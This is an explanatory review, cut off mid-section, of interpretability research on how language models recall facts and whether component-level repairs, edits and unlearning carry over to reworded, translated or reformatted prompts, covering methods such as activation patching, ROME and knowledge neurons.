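# Whether repairs to a language model's factual recall hold up under rewording, translation and new formats

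## How a model recalls a fact and what it means to repair an error

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Training stores many facts in the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes, and the model can state many of these facts without looking anything up. For example, given "The capital of France is", it continues with "Paris". This is called factual recall. It sometimes fails even though the weights contain the fact. A model may complete one sentence about a country's capital wrongly but correctly answer a differently worded question about the same capital. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, trace such errors to particular parts of the network and try to correct them there. They usually find the correction using a single wording of the question. Anyone who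 wants to use the correction needs to know whether it also works on other wordings, in other languages or inside a longer text. Testing this also helps check whether the researchers understood the error.

### From prompt to answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of similar layers. The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Every position in the prompt then carries its own vector up through the layers, and each layer reads that vector and adds something to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. For the token at position *i*, layer ℓ performs the update

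$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where *a* comes from the layer's attention heads and *m* from its MLP (multilayer perceptron).

Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much to take from each earlier position and what to copy from it. No position can draw on later ones. An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, passes the result through a nonlinear function to get the activations of the layer's neurons, and multiplies those by a second matrix. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position ("is" in the example) into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

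The standard account of how information moves through a model when it recalls a fact comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied two older models, GPT-2 XL with 48 layers and GPT-J with 28, testing each on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. Their main method, called knockout, was to block part of the computation and measure how the prediction changed.

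The first stage is fact lookup. At the last token of the subject ("France"), the model adds attributes of the subject to the vector. When Geva and colleagues used this vector to rank the tokens in the vocabulary, close to half of the top 50 in the higher layers were words that occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Zeroing the early MLP layers at that position, ten layers at a time, cut this share by about 88%, while zeroing the attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

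Meanwhile, the final position has to receive the relation, here "capital of", in a step called relation propagation. Blocking the final position from attending to tokens outside the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 35–45%. This effect peaked at lower layers than the effect of blocking the subject.

The last step is attribute extraction, in which attention heads in the middle and upper layers transfer the requested attribute from the subject's vector to the final position. Blocking this step lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. For 68% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the eventual answer was the top token in the output of at least one attention layer, compared with 31% for MLP layers. The answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads select an attribute rather than just copying whatever is most prominent. In 30% of these extractions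 in GPT-2 XL, and 39% in GPT-J, a head's own weights also encoded the pairing of subject and attribute, so even in the standard account, facts are not stored only in MLP layers.

Later work supports the same broad account but complicates the details. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews findings that several mechanisms contribute additively to an answer. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models and found that early MLP layers matter most in the GPT and Llama families, while the earliest attention layers matter more in models based on Qwen. Their evidence for Qwen is somewhat uneven. Restoring the attention layers had a large effect, but feeding those layers corrupted values did little harm, and the team had to zero them to confirm the result.

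*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) examines fact lookup in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The subject's vector was usually ready early, on average around layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen, but several layers had to process it first, and for about 80% of facts a different set of layers could do the same processing. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) makes a more radical proposal. In a one-layer transformer trained on random pairings, the subject's initial vector held the facts and the MLP only selected among them. The same frozen MLP worked on entirely new pairings once the researchers had suitably re-initialised the subject vectors. A result from a one-layer model can't be assumed to hold for large models, but it shows that an MLP can be essential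 to recall without storing the fact.

### Telling a recall error from ignorance

A model may answer wrongly because it lacks the fact or because it fails to retrieve a fact it has stored, and the wrong answer alone is not enough to tell which. The term "recall error" covers only the second case, in which the model can produce the right answer under some other prompt.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built a test for this that needs no access to the network's interior. It consists of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which nearly every large model has in its training data. To check whether a model has stored a fact, the researchers give it the article's own text up to the point where the answer would come. The model either continues the sentence or answers a question placed there. To check whether it can recall the fact, they ask four questions with no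 article text: two in the direction in which the article states the fact, two in the reverse direction, each pair in one wording close to the article and one more natural. The model answers every question eight times. If *c* answers are correct and *i* incorrect, the question's grade is

$$g(q) = \frac{c}{c+i}$$

and the model passes with a grade above 0.5. One pass on the two storage tasks is enough to count the fact as stored. To count as known, it needs a pass on all four questions.

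In a test of 13 models with more than four million answers, the strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They still failed to recall between a quarter and a third when they had to answer immediately, but only 11–12% when they could first generate intermediate reasoning. Obscure facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% from the most visited, but it directly recalled 63.3% of the stored obscure facts, compared with 84.6% of the stored popular ones. The strict all-four rule raises the count of recall failures, since one failed reverse question is enough. Even so, missing knowledge explains only a small part of these models' errors on this test.

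Calderon and colleagues compared grades on the two kinds of wording in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference. Rewording could still affect individual facts, because the tests compared distributions, which can stay the same when some grades rise and others fall. Both wordings were also plain English questions, so the result doesn't cover other languages or formats.

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tested recall of individual facts, using questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six. It changed the text around each question, for example by adding an instruction to be truthful or by writing in the voice of a hesitant user. Between 4% and 14% of the answers became wrong, depending on the model, the dataset and the added text. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when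 the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses. The questions that failed only partly overlapped between additions, with the failures shared by any two making up 29–47% of all their failures. Which facts a model fails to recall therefore depends on the prompt, even when the average hardly changes.

### Activation patching

To explain an error, researchers need a diagnosis, which is a claim that a particular component causes the error by working in a particular way. A component here is any part of the network that they can change separately, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. Researchers usually look for a diagnosis with activation patching. An activation is the value that a component computes for a given prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs of the model, which go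 as follows for the example.

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The capital of France is", and the researcher saves the activations of its components.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The capital of Italy is" and answers "Rome".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Italian prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run.

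If the answer now shifts towards "Paris", the component carries information that matters for the choice between the two. Repeating the third run for every component gives a map of the network. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, measured the shift as a difference in the probability of the right answer *o*, which they call the indirect effect:

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{patched}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

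Zhang and Nanda recommend comparing logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. They subtract the logit of "Rome" from the logit of "Paris" and rescale the difference so that 0 means no effect and 1 means full restoration. They prefer logits because a probability cannot fall below zero. If corruption has already pushed the right answer's probability close to zero, measuring probability cannot reveal a component that pushes it down further. Such a component may be what causes a recall error.

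A natural way to diagnose an error is to compare a prompt the model answers correctly with one it answers incorrectly. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind, though on a task other than factual recall. Copying activations from correct runs into failing ones showed, in three model families, that late attention layers restored the correct answer and late MLP layers corrupted it. Such results don't necessarily locate the fault, because a component near the end of the network may already carry the finished answer, and copying its activations will then correct the output wherever the fault arose.

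The choice of corrupted prompt also affects which parts of the network appear to matter. Meng and colleagues added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens instead of swapping France for Italy. The noise was strong enough to obscure the subject. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, it lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring MLP activations at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention there recovered only 1.6. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network store facts.

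Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on 145 pairs of prompts, once with noise and once with a swapped subject. The noise produced a clear peak in the MLP layers around layer 16. The peak hardly stood out with the swapped subject, and across different settings the noise peak was two to five times as high. They suspect that noise, which was absent from the model's training, disrupts more than the information about the subject. Their evidence comes from another task, in which GPT-2 small must pick the right one of two names. The heads that copy names normally put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Under noise they put 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the other, while swapping the names left their behaviour intact.

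They do not dismiss the results from noise, and on some arithmetic tasks the swap gave the sharper peak. They also found that patching several neighbouring layers at once, as Meng and colleagues had done, typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the layers' separate effects. The middle MLP layers may well matter for recall, but how much they stand out depends a good deal on the patching method, so the case for aiming a repair at them is uncertain too.

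### Kinds of repair

A repair is a change to a component that makes the model give the right answer. The most direct way is to overwrite, strengthen or zero out a component's activation while the model runs. The patched run is already a repair of this type, but it is impractical because it needs a correct run to copy from. A fixed rule, such as doubling the output of a certain attention head, needs no such run. Both kinds of repair work only while the intervention is applied.

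Another method, steering, adds the same vector to the activations on every prompt. Simhi and colleagues averaged the activations of 48 attention heads over correct answers (*F*) and over wrong answers (*H*), and shifted each new activation *E* along the difference, with a number α setting the strength:

$$E' = E + \alpha(F - H)$$

Since the vector is the same for all questions, it cannot supply the answer to any particular one. If the model now gives the right ocean or animal, the answer must have come from its own weights or from chance.

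Changing the weights themselves makes the repair permanent. The best-known method is ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, from Meng and colleagues. It treats the second matrix of an MLP layer, *W*, as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key *k* is the activation inside the MLP at the subject's last token, averaged over a number of random preceding texts. The value *v* is the output that makes the model give the desired answer, and the method finds it by optimisation. ROME then changes the matrix so that it returns *v* for *k* and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible:

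$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^{T}$$

Here *C* summarises which keys are common in ordinary text, and Λ is proportional to the gap between the new value and the value the old matrix returned.

### Repairs and edits

Meng and colleagues used ROME to insert false facts rather than to correct mistakes. For instance, they made GPT-2 XL describe the physicist Pierre Curie as working in medicine. This kind of change is an edit, which replaces one stored answer with another, often a false one. They chose falsehoods because earlier tests had often used new answers to which the model already gave a high probability, which made editing look easier than it is. Their dataset, CounterFact, contains 21,919 false statements that the model scores low before editing, each with two paraphrased prompts to test whether the model still gives the new answer when the prompt is reworded.

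In GPT-2 XL, ROME succeeded in 100% of cases on the wording used for the edit and in 96.4% on paraphrases. An edit counted as a success if the new answer became more probable than the old one by any margin. The edit was weaker on paraphrases, where the average gap between the two probabilities was 62.7 points, compared with 97.9 on the original wording.

Most evidence on transfer, meaning whether a change found on one kind of prompt also works on another, comes from edits because they are convenient to study. Edits insert false answers that the model would be unlikely to give otherwise, so their effects are easy to recognise. Researchers can also use the same list of edits on any model, while real errors differ from model to model and have to be found first.

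Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, tested editing on errors that models had actually made. They noted that common editing datasets are built without checking whether the model was wrong beforehand; on three of them, Llama2-7B already answered 37–61% of the questions correctly. They used Wikidata facts to collect more than 12,000 verified wrong answers from each of three models, then tried seven editing methods on a sample of about 2,000 per model. One fine-tuning method that scored almost 100% on the older datasets corrected only about 60% of the errors in two of the models. On rephrased, yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed questions about the same facts, every method brought slight gains or made the results worse, except one that writes the correct fact into the prompt.

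This is the closest thing to a large test of weight repairs on real mistakes, though it mixes recall errors with ignorance and outdated information. It also points to a difference between edits and repairs. An edit has to override a correct answer that the model already stores, and if a reworded question brings that answer back, the old fact was still reachable. A repair of a recall error is helped by the stored fact, because that fact is the intended answer. If the repair fails on a new wording, the cause may be different, so success rates measured on edits do not carry over directly to repairs.

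### Changing the prompt and counting recoveries

Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", and a repair makes it answer "Canberra". The prompt follows the template "The capital of X is", where X is the subject. The prompt can change in four ways while the fact stays the same.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Rewording | "Australia's capital is the city of" |
| Translation | "La capitale de l'Australie est" |
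| Question format | "Which city is the capital of Australia: Sydney, Canberra or Melbourne?" |
| Longer context | Several paragraphs about Australian rivers, followed by "The capital of Australia is" |

Even the rewording in the first row changes the information available when the network processes the subject. In the original template, "The capital of" comes before the subject, so the vector at "Australia" can already reflect the requested relation. In the reworded version, the subject comes first, and its vector is computed before the relation appears. Hochman and colleagues looked for an effect of this order on fact lookup and saw no strong trend, but they had few prompts with the subject first.

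Reversed questions, such as "Canberra is the capital of", do not belong on the list. They have a different answer, and Meng and colleagues found that editing a fact in one direction does not change the model's recall in the other.

The measure of success is the recovery rate, the share of previously wrong answers that the repair makes right:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{answers wrong before and right after the repair}}{\text{answers wrong before the repair}}$$

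In a steering experiment by Simhi and colleagues on the TriviaQA question set, adding the vector corrected 13–21% of the errors on facts the model had shown it could recall, and 5–7% of the errors on facts it had failed to produce in six attempts. The gap supports their method of separating recall errors from missing knowledge. The 5–7% figure suggests that six attempts miss some stored facts, or that the model sometimes produces the right answer by chance.

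Accuracy combines the answers a repair fixes with those the model already got right, while the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that the repair fixes. If a model already answers 40 of 100 reworded questions correctly and a repair fixes 15 of the other 60 without spoiling any correct answers, accuracy reaches 55%, but the recovery rate is 25%. The recovery rate ignores correct answers that the repair spoils, so those need a separate count. A low recovery rate on new prompts is also hard to interpret without knowing how well a new repair, found using those prompts, would have done.

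## The view that a repair which fails on rewording fixed a route and not the fact

Suppose the repair that turned "Sydney" into "Canberra" does nothing for "Australia's capital is the city of", which the model still completes with "Sydney". One explanation is that the repair never touched the fact and only corrected something the model uses for the first wording. A route is the chain of components through which one kind of prompt reaches and outputs a fact. On this view, the repair fixed a route and left the stored fact as it was. The reasoning goes as follows:

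1. One component holds the fact, and every prompt that uses the fact depends on that component.
2. A repair that corrects the fact in that component should therefore correct the answer under every wording.
3. This repair corrects the answer under one wording but not under another.
4. So the repair did not correct the fact in that component. It changed something particular to the first wording.

The argument applies only when a repair fails on a new wording. A repair that carries over may still have missed the component that holds the fact, because two wordings can share part of a route. The argument also assumes that the repair was strong enough and that nothing else goes wrong on the new wording.

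### ROME and AttnEdit

The argument grew out of work on GPT-2 XL by Meng and colleagues, who proposed that middle MLP layers recall facts about the subject and that attention in later layers only copies the result to the end of the prompt. If so, changing the MLP should change the fact itself, while changing the attention weights should affect only how the model retrieves it for a particular prompt.

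ROME edits to a middle MLP layer fit this prediction. They carried over to nearly all paraphrases in GPT-2 XL and to 99.1% in the larger GPT-J. In tests across many combinations of layer and token, edits at the last token of the subject generalised best. Their generalisation peaked at the 18th layer, within the range where effects were strongest in activation patching. Edits at other tokens either generalised poorly or also affected similar subjects.

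A second method, AttnEdit, tested the other half of the prediction. It fine-tunes (trains further) the weights that control which parts of the text the attention heads of layer 33 draw on and what they copy. Attention had its largest causal effect at this layer, which is why it was chosen. ROME and AttnEdit were each used to teach the model that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and both edited models gave the new location on the original prompt. Given the prompt "What is the Eiffel Tower?", the AttnEdit model went back to calling it a symbol of France, while the ROME model called it the symbol of Rome. Asked to continue "The Eiffel Tower is right across from", the ROME model named St. Peter's Basilica, and the AttnEdit model named the Eiffel Tower itself.

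This comparison was qualitative, based on samples of generated text about one landmark. The two methods also differ in how they change the weights, as well as where. AttnEdit uses ordinary training with a limit on how far each weight may move, while ROME optimises its new value over many random preceding texts, which makes the edit more likely to work in different contexts. In the main experiment, Meng and colleagues applied the same kind of limited training to an MLP layer, and it succeeded on 99.1% of cases with the original wording but only 48.7% with paraphrases. AttnEdit may therefore have failed to generalise because of how it changed the weights, rather than because it changed attention.

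### Choosing components by output or by mechanism

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of choosing which model components to edit, keeping the training method the same. They used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

The first approach, which they call output tracing, ranks components by how much each affects the model's final answer. One example is causal tracing, the form of activation patching that Meng and colleagues used. Another is attribution patching, a faster approximation of activation patching.

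The second approach looks for the components that carry out fact lookup. To detect lookup before the model gave an answer, the researchers trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. They used one of their datasets, which lists 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. Probe accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models, so they selected the MLPs in those layers. Some attention heads in this range also affected the result, but the researchers left them out because earlier work had attributed lookup mainly to MLPs.

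The answers in their other dataset, CounterFact, are too varied for such probes, so the team used path patching there. This method measures the effect of one component on another along a single connection. They first identified the heads and MLPs that act directly on the output and treated these as the extraction mechanism. They then selected the MLPs that most affected the answer through that mechanism.

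Each edit fine-tuned only the selected components, using a weighted sum of three losses:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{injection}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{retain}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{SFT}}$$

The first term rewards the new false answer, the second preserves the other facts in the dataset, and the third preserves performance on ordinary text. As baselines, the researchers trained the whole network, all the MLPs, a random set of components and a random set of MLPs. They gave the output-tracing, fact-lookup and random selections the same number of weights.

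### Results on multiple-choice questions

Almost every selection of components gave nearly perfect results on the wording used for training, "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of", but the results differed on multiple-choice questions. When Guo and colleagues assigned wrong sports to 16 or 64 individual athletes, the models edited at fact lookup chose the new sport more often than all the others, by more than 40 percentage points. On CounterFact, editing at fact lookup also gave the best results on multiple-choice questions. It usually did best on paraphrases too, though editing a random set of components gave better paraphrase results when the team edited the facts in four successive batches.

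They also tried unlearning, which removes a fact without putting another in its place. They applied it to the fact that basketball players play basketball, then measured how often the models still answered "basketball" when asked for those players' sport.

| Components trained | Original wording | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Whole network | 0.0% | 19.6% |
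| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |

The attribution-patching row shows a clear case of the failure the argument describes. The model stopped giving the answer on the original wording but still gave it on three quarters of the multiple-choice questions. Both forms of output tracing, which choose components by their effect on the output, did worse than training the whole network, which came much closer to fact lookup.

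The random baselines are harder to judge because the researchers tuned the training settings for causal tracing, fact lookup and the whole network, then reused those settings for the random selections. On the basketball task, training random components caused hardly any unlearning even on the original wording, where the model still gave the true sport 95.2% of the time.

### Retraining and probes

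A model may stop giving an answer but still store it. To check for this, Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes targeted by the edits, then asked about the other half. If an edit had only blocked access to the facts, retraining on some of them might restore access to the rest.

After edits based on causal tracing, the models recovered up to 63% of the answers they had supposedly forgotten, compared with about 20% after fact-lookup edits. Guessing among the dataset's three sports could get about a third of the answers right, so the 20% may not reflect surviving knowledge. However, training the whole network, all the MLPs or random components gave results close to those of fact lookup. The test is therefore stronger evidence against causal tracing than for fact lookup. The test was uninformative on CounterFact, because no edited model recovered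 more than 7%.

The team also trained probes on athletes whose facts they had not edited, then applied them to athletes whose facts they had. After output-tracing edits, the probes could still read the true sport in the early layers, with accuracy peaking at almost 100%. After fact-lookup edits, the true sport was much harder to read, and the new sport appeared earlier and more consistently. In Gemma-2-9B, some baselines did about as well as the fact-lookup edits.

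The order of the layers explains part of this result. Changing the weights of a late layer cannot alter the activations in earlier layers, so an edit to late MLPs must leave the true sport readable there, whatever it does to the final answer. The probes confirm that late edits leave the result of fact lookup in place, but the multiple-choice questions are the better test of whether a differently worded prompt can use that result.

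### Why output tracing can favour extraction

According to Guo and colleagues, output tracing tends to rank attribute extraction above fact lookup because it measures each component's effect on the output. Extraction components act directly on the answer, so changing one has a large effect, while lookup is spread over several MLPs that each contribute only part of the subject's attributes. Extraction also includes converting the attribute into the format the prompt requires. A model with edited extraction components can still look up the old fact, and a multiple-choice question may bring it out by another route.

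Their component counts support this account better for attribution patching than for causal tracing. For an edit of 16 CounterFact facts, attribution patching selected 60% of the weights in the extraction MLPs and half of those in the extraction heads, but 9% of those in the fact-lookup MLPs. Causal tracing selected 30% of the weights in each extraction group and 36% of the lookup weights. Causal tracing also first led Meng and colleagues to the middle MLPs in GPT-2 XL. So output tracing doesn't always miss the lookup stage, and the poor results of causal tracing need further explanation.

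### From edits to recall errors

All these experiments overwrote or removed facts that the models had recalled correctly. In a multiple-choice question about an athlete whose sport was edited, the true sport is one of the options, and a working lookup stage will favour it. An edit that does not change the lookup stage is therefore likely to fail.

A working lookup stage helps the repair of a recall error, and the fault may lie in the route that the failing prompt takes, in which case the route is the right thing to repair. If the repair then fails on a second wording, that wording may have a fault of its own. It would be true that the repair fixed a route and not the fact, but this would be evidence only against a diagnosis that blamed fact lookup, not one that had blamed the route from the start.

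The results from edits are more relevant when lookup is weak, for instance because the subject is obscure. Several wordings might then fail for the same reason, and strengthening lookup should help with all of them, but a repair to extraction might make the answer more likely only for the wording the researchers used.

### Edits that carry over without reaching the store

When Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player to golf, most selections performed about equally well, and fact lookup was only slightly ahead on multiple-choice questions. This is probably because the model didn't have to change each athlete separately. It could learn one general substitution, such as golf for basketball, almost anywhere between lookup and output. Facts that share a pattern are therefore a poor test of where a repair acted. The clearest evidence for fact lookup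 comes from edits to individual athletes, each randomly assigned one of two wrong sports.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, had already found that edits can succeed away from the place where tracing locates a fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one through the MLP layers, and edited it at several layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%. They also found no connection between tracing results and success on paraphrases. They suggest this is because an edit in one layer can override information that other layers have added. Guo and colleagues reply that these results apply to output tracing and do not rule out other ways of choosing components.

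*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reports a related result for steering models towards truthful answers, a task other than factual recall. It compared 16 attention heads that an earlier method had singled out with 16 chosen at random. The random heads often worked just as well once the researchers had optimised the intervention for each set.

### Models with facts in known places

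In ordinary models, nobody knows for certain which weights hold a fact, so researchers have also trained models after choosing those weights themselves. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, taught Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B facts about invented authors. For one tenth of these facts, they trained only a random 10% of the vectors in the MLPs' second matrices. They then tried to make the models forget those facts, either by training the same vectors or by training another random 10%.

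Across four unlearning methods, training the vectors that held the facts did not reliably give a better balance between forgetting and keeping other knowledge than training the wrong region, which did not hold them. Every comparison had a p-value above 0.3, so chance could easily account for the difference. With five runs per condition, the experiment could have missed a small advantage, but the measured differences were small and sometimes favoured the wrong region. The team also trained each MLP to match the outputs of a model that had never learned the facts, and the wrong region could do this about as well as the right one. At least on these measures, a change outside the region that holds the facts can therefore have much the same effect as a change inside it.

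*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) reported a more favourable result for targeting the weights that store the information. The researchers confined personal details of invented people to chosen weights in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, then tested three existing unlearning methods. They scored each method by how well its changes separated the weights that held the data from the rest, with 0.5 for no separation and 1 for perfect separation. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of the three scored 0.515, although it suppressed the answers well. A fourth method, which was given the locations of the correct weights, scored 0.915.

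To test whether the data was gone, the researchers briefly trained the models to answer questions about other people, then asked up to 200 times about each person they were meant to forget. The method that was given the location of the right weights leaked the fewest email addresses. For phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, the best ordinary method prevented leaks just as well.

Lee and colleagues measured the model's output straight after unlearning, while Boglioni and colleagues also tried to restore the data. Targeting where the data is stored may make little difference to the answers at first but still matter when someone trains the model again. However, Lee and colleagues varied only the targeted region, whereas the method with access to the right weights in *LACUNA* also used a different training objective from its competitors, so its advantage is harder to attribute to location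 alone.

It is also unclear how often targeting helps in models trained in the usual way. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) notes that work on editing and unlearning often reports large gains over random selection. It suggests this is because such work deals mostly with factual knowledge in MLPs, whose role shifts less than attention's during further training. But when Lee and colleagues tested three existing methods of selecting MLP vectors for unlearning, random selection beat all three.

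### Whether there is one shared store

The argument's first premise requires every prompt that uses a fact to depend on the same component. This can be true in a network designed for it. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) studies models with a memory divided into units called experts. For each fact, one expert had a weight of 0.93–0.98 when the model answered a direct question, and interfering with a different expert left recall intact. The study then checks whether the model reads the same expert when the fact is the second step of a two-step question. One edit can be expected to change both uses only if it does. The same check would be needed before applying the argument to two wordings in an ordinary model, where the neurons that matter for a fact may change with the question.

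ROME edits can pass paraphrase tests and still revert when text about the old answer comes before the prompt, which gives some reason to doubt that ordinary models store a fact in a single place. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then began prompts with a repetition of the old answer, a Wikipedia summary about it, or a question that mentioned it. The ROME edits carried over to 95–99% of paraphrases, but with the added text the model went back to the old answer in 38–62% of cases. These rates don't apply to edits in general, because the researchers built the test from cases in which they had seen edits revert.

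Xie and colleagues traced the reversions largely to attention heads in the later layers, which brought the old answer to the final position. In the early layers, the old answer still ranked below the new one at the subject's last token, so the edit still held where ROME had made it. They conclude that the heads' own weights encode the old fact, which agrees with Geva and colleagues' earlier finding that some heads encode subject-attribute pairs. But the added text pointed to the old answer, so the heads may also have copied part of it from there.

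Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, tested the premise without adding such hints. They fine-tuned four models on invented facts about which actors had appeared together in films. They then ran the original model on a prompt, switching to the fine-tuned weights at selected tokens to see where the model needed them to produce the new fact.

Using the new weights at both the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt restored nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance, while using them everywhere else restored almost none. In some models and sentences, one of the two places was enough. The model could add the new information while processing the actor's name, as in the standard account of fact lookup, or retrieve it at the end of the prompt. In Gemma and Llama 3, retrieval at the end depended on fact-specific weights in the late MLPs and the attention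 output matrices.

GPT-2 XL, the model in which Meng and colleagues developed their hypothesis, seemed to rely most on adding the information at the name. Retrieval at the end was much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3, so the first premise may describe the older model better than newer ones. The facts in this experiment came from fine-tuning, and models may store facts from their original training differently. But if a fact has two such sets of weights, a repair to one set can fail on a wording that relies on the other, even though the repair changed weights that hold the fact.

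## The view that many facts have no single place to repair

On a rival view, different prompts about the same fact can depend on different components. Some neurons help the model complete "The capital of Australia is", and others help it complete "Australia's capital is the city of". Repairing the first group leaves the second answer wrong, even though the researchers correctly diagnosed the prompt they studied. They could not have fixed both answers by finding a deeper store, because this fact has no single store.

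Different neurons could matter for different wordings even if the model stored the fact in one place, because it could use different neurons to retrieve it. A repair made at that place would then work for every wording. The view that many facts have no single place to repair is right only if, for those facts, the different neurons don't draw on a shared source that a repair could target. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on single MLP neurons, in which researchers erased or overwrote facts that the models could already recall.

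### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed that a handful of MLP neurons express each fact. They called these knowledge neurons, and the claim that models recall facts through them is called the knowledge-neuron thesis. They worked with BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in a blank in a sentence using the text on both sides.

They found the neurons with a method called integrated gradients. A gradient measures how much the probability of the right answer changes when a neuron's activation changes slightly. A single gradient can mislead, for instance when a neuron is already so active that a little more makes no difference. The method therefore starts the neuron at zero, raises it in steps to its normal activation $\bar{w}$, and adds up the gradients along the way:

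$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar{w}\int_{0}^{1}\frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar{w})}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

Here $P(\alpha\bar{w})$ is the probability of the right answer when the neuron has a fraction α of its normal activation. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps. Because only one neuron changes, the exact score equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, which is how much zeroing the neuron would lower the answer's probability. The score is therefore a form of output tracing and may favour components near the output for the same reason. Most of the neurons that Dai and colleagues identified with it in BERT were in the top layers.

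For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least 20% of the highest score. From these, they kept only the neurons shared by most of the prompts for the same fact. They assumed that neurons for grammar or word choice would vary between prompts, while neurons for the fact would not. This left about four neurons per fact. On average, setting their activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% of its original value, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Doubling is the closest of these tests to a repair, but we can't tell from the average increase how many wrong answers became right.

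The filter discards every neuron that matters for only one wording, so this procedure could not reveal whether recall of some facts depends mostly on such neurons.

### How many neurons two wordings share

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, left out the filter and counted how often the same neurons came up. They used ParaRel, a dataset with several English fill-in templates for each relation, which gave them 27,610 facts. For each wording *i* of a fact they found a set of neurons $N_i$. Their consistency score is the share of all these neurons that appear for more than one wording:

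$$CS = \frac{\left|\{n : n \text{ is in more than one } N_i\}\right|}{\left|\bigcup_i N_i\right|}$$

Suppose that three wordings of the Canberra fact give the neurons {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, E, F}. Two of the six different neurons, A and B, appear more than once, so the score is 2/6, or 0.33. A stricter score that counted only neurons found for every wording would be 1/6. Chen and colleagues preferred the looser version because localisation methods make mistakes, and a neuron that the method misses for one wording can still count.

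They classed a fact as consistent if it scored above 0.1, which is a low threshold. Suppose three wordings of a fact have five neurons each. If two of the wordings share one neuron and there is no other overlap, the score is 1/14, or 0.07. With two such shared neurons, the score is 2/13, or 0.15, and the fact counts as consistent.

Many facts still failed. Chen and colleagues ran three localisation methods on each model, and all three classed 42% of the facts in GPT-2 as inconsistent, 55% in Llama-2-7B and 77% in Llama-3-8B. With a cut-off chosen by a standard procedure for splitting data into two groups, the figures were 53%, 70% and 70%. They also report a highly significant difference in scores between consistent and inconsistent facts, but this was inevitable because they had sorted the facts by score.

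In Llama-3-8B, even the facts labelled "consistent" had little overlap between the neurons found for different wordings, and the inconsistent ones had almost none. The average score was 0.16–0.19 for consistent facts, depending on the method, and 0.03 for inconsistent ones. Most of the neurons for a typical "consistent" fact were therefore found for only one wording.

### Erasing the neurons

Chen and colleagues next erased facts by setting the MLP weights of the selected neurons to zero. They did this either for the neurons found for one wording of a fact or for all the neurons found for any wording of it (the union). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a rise means general damage. The results for Llama-3-8B follow.

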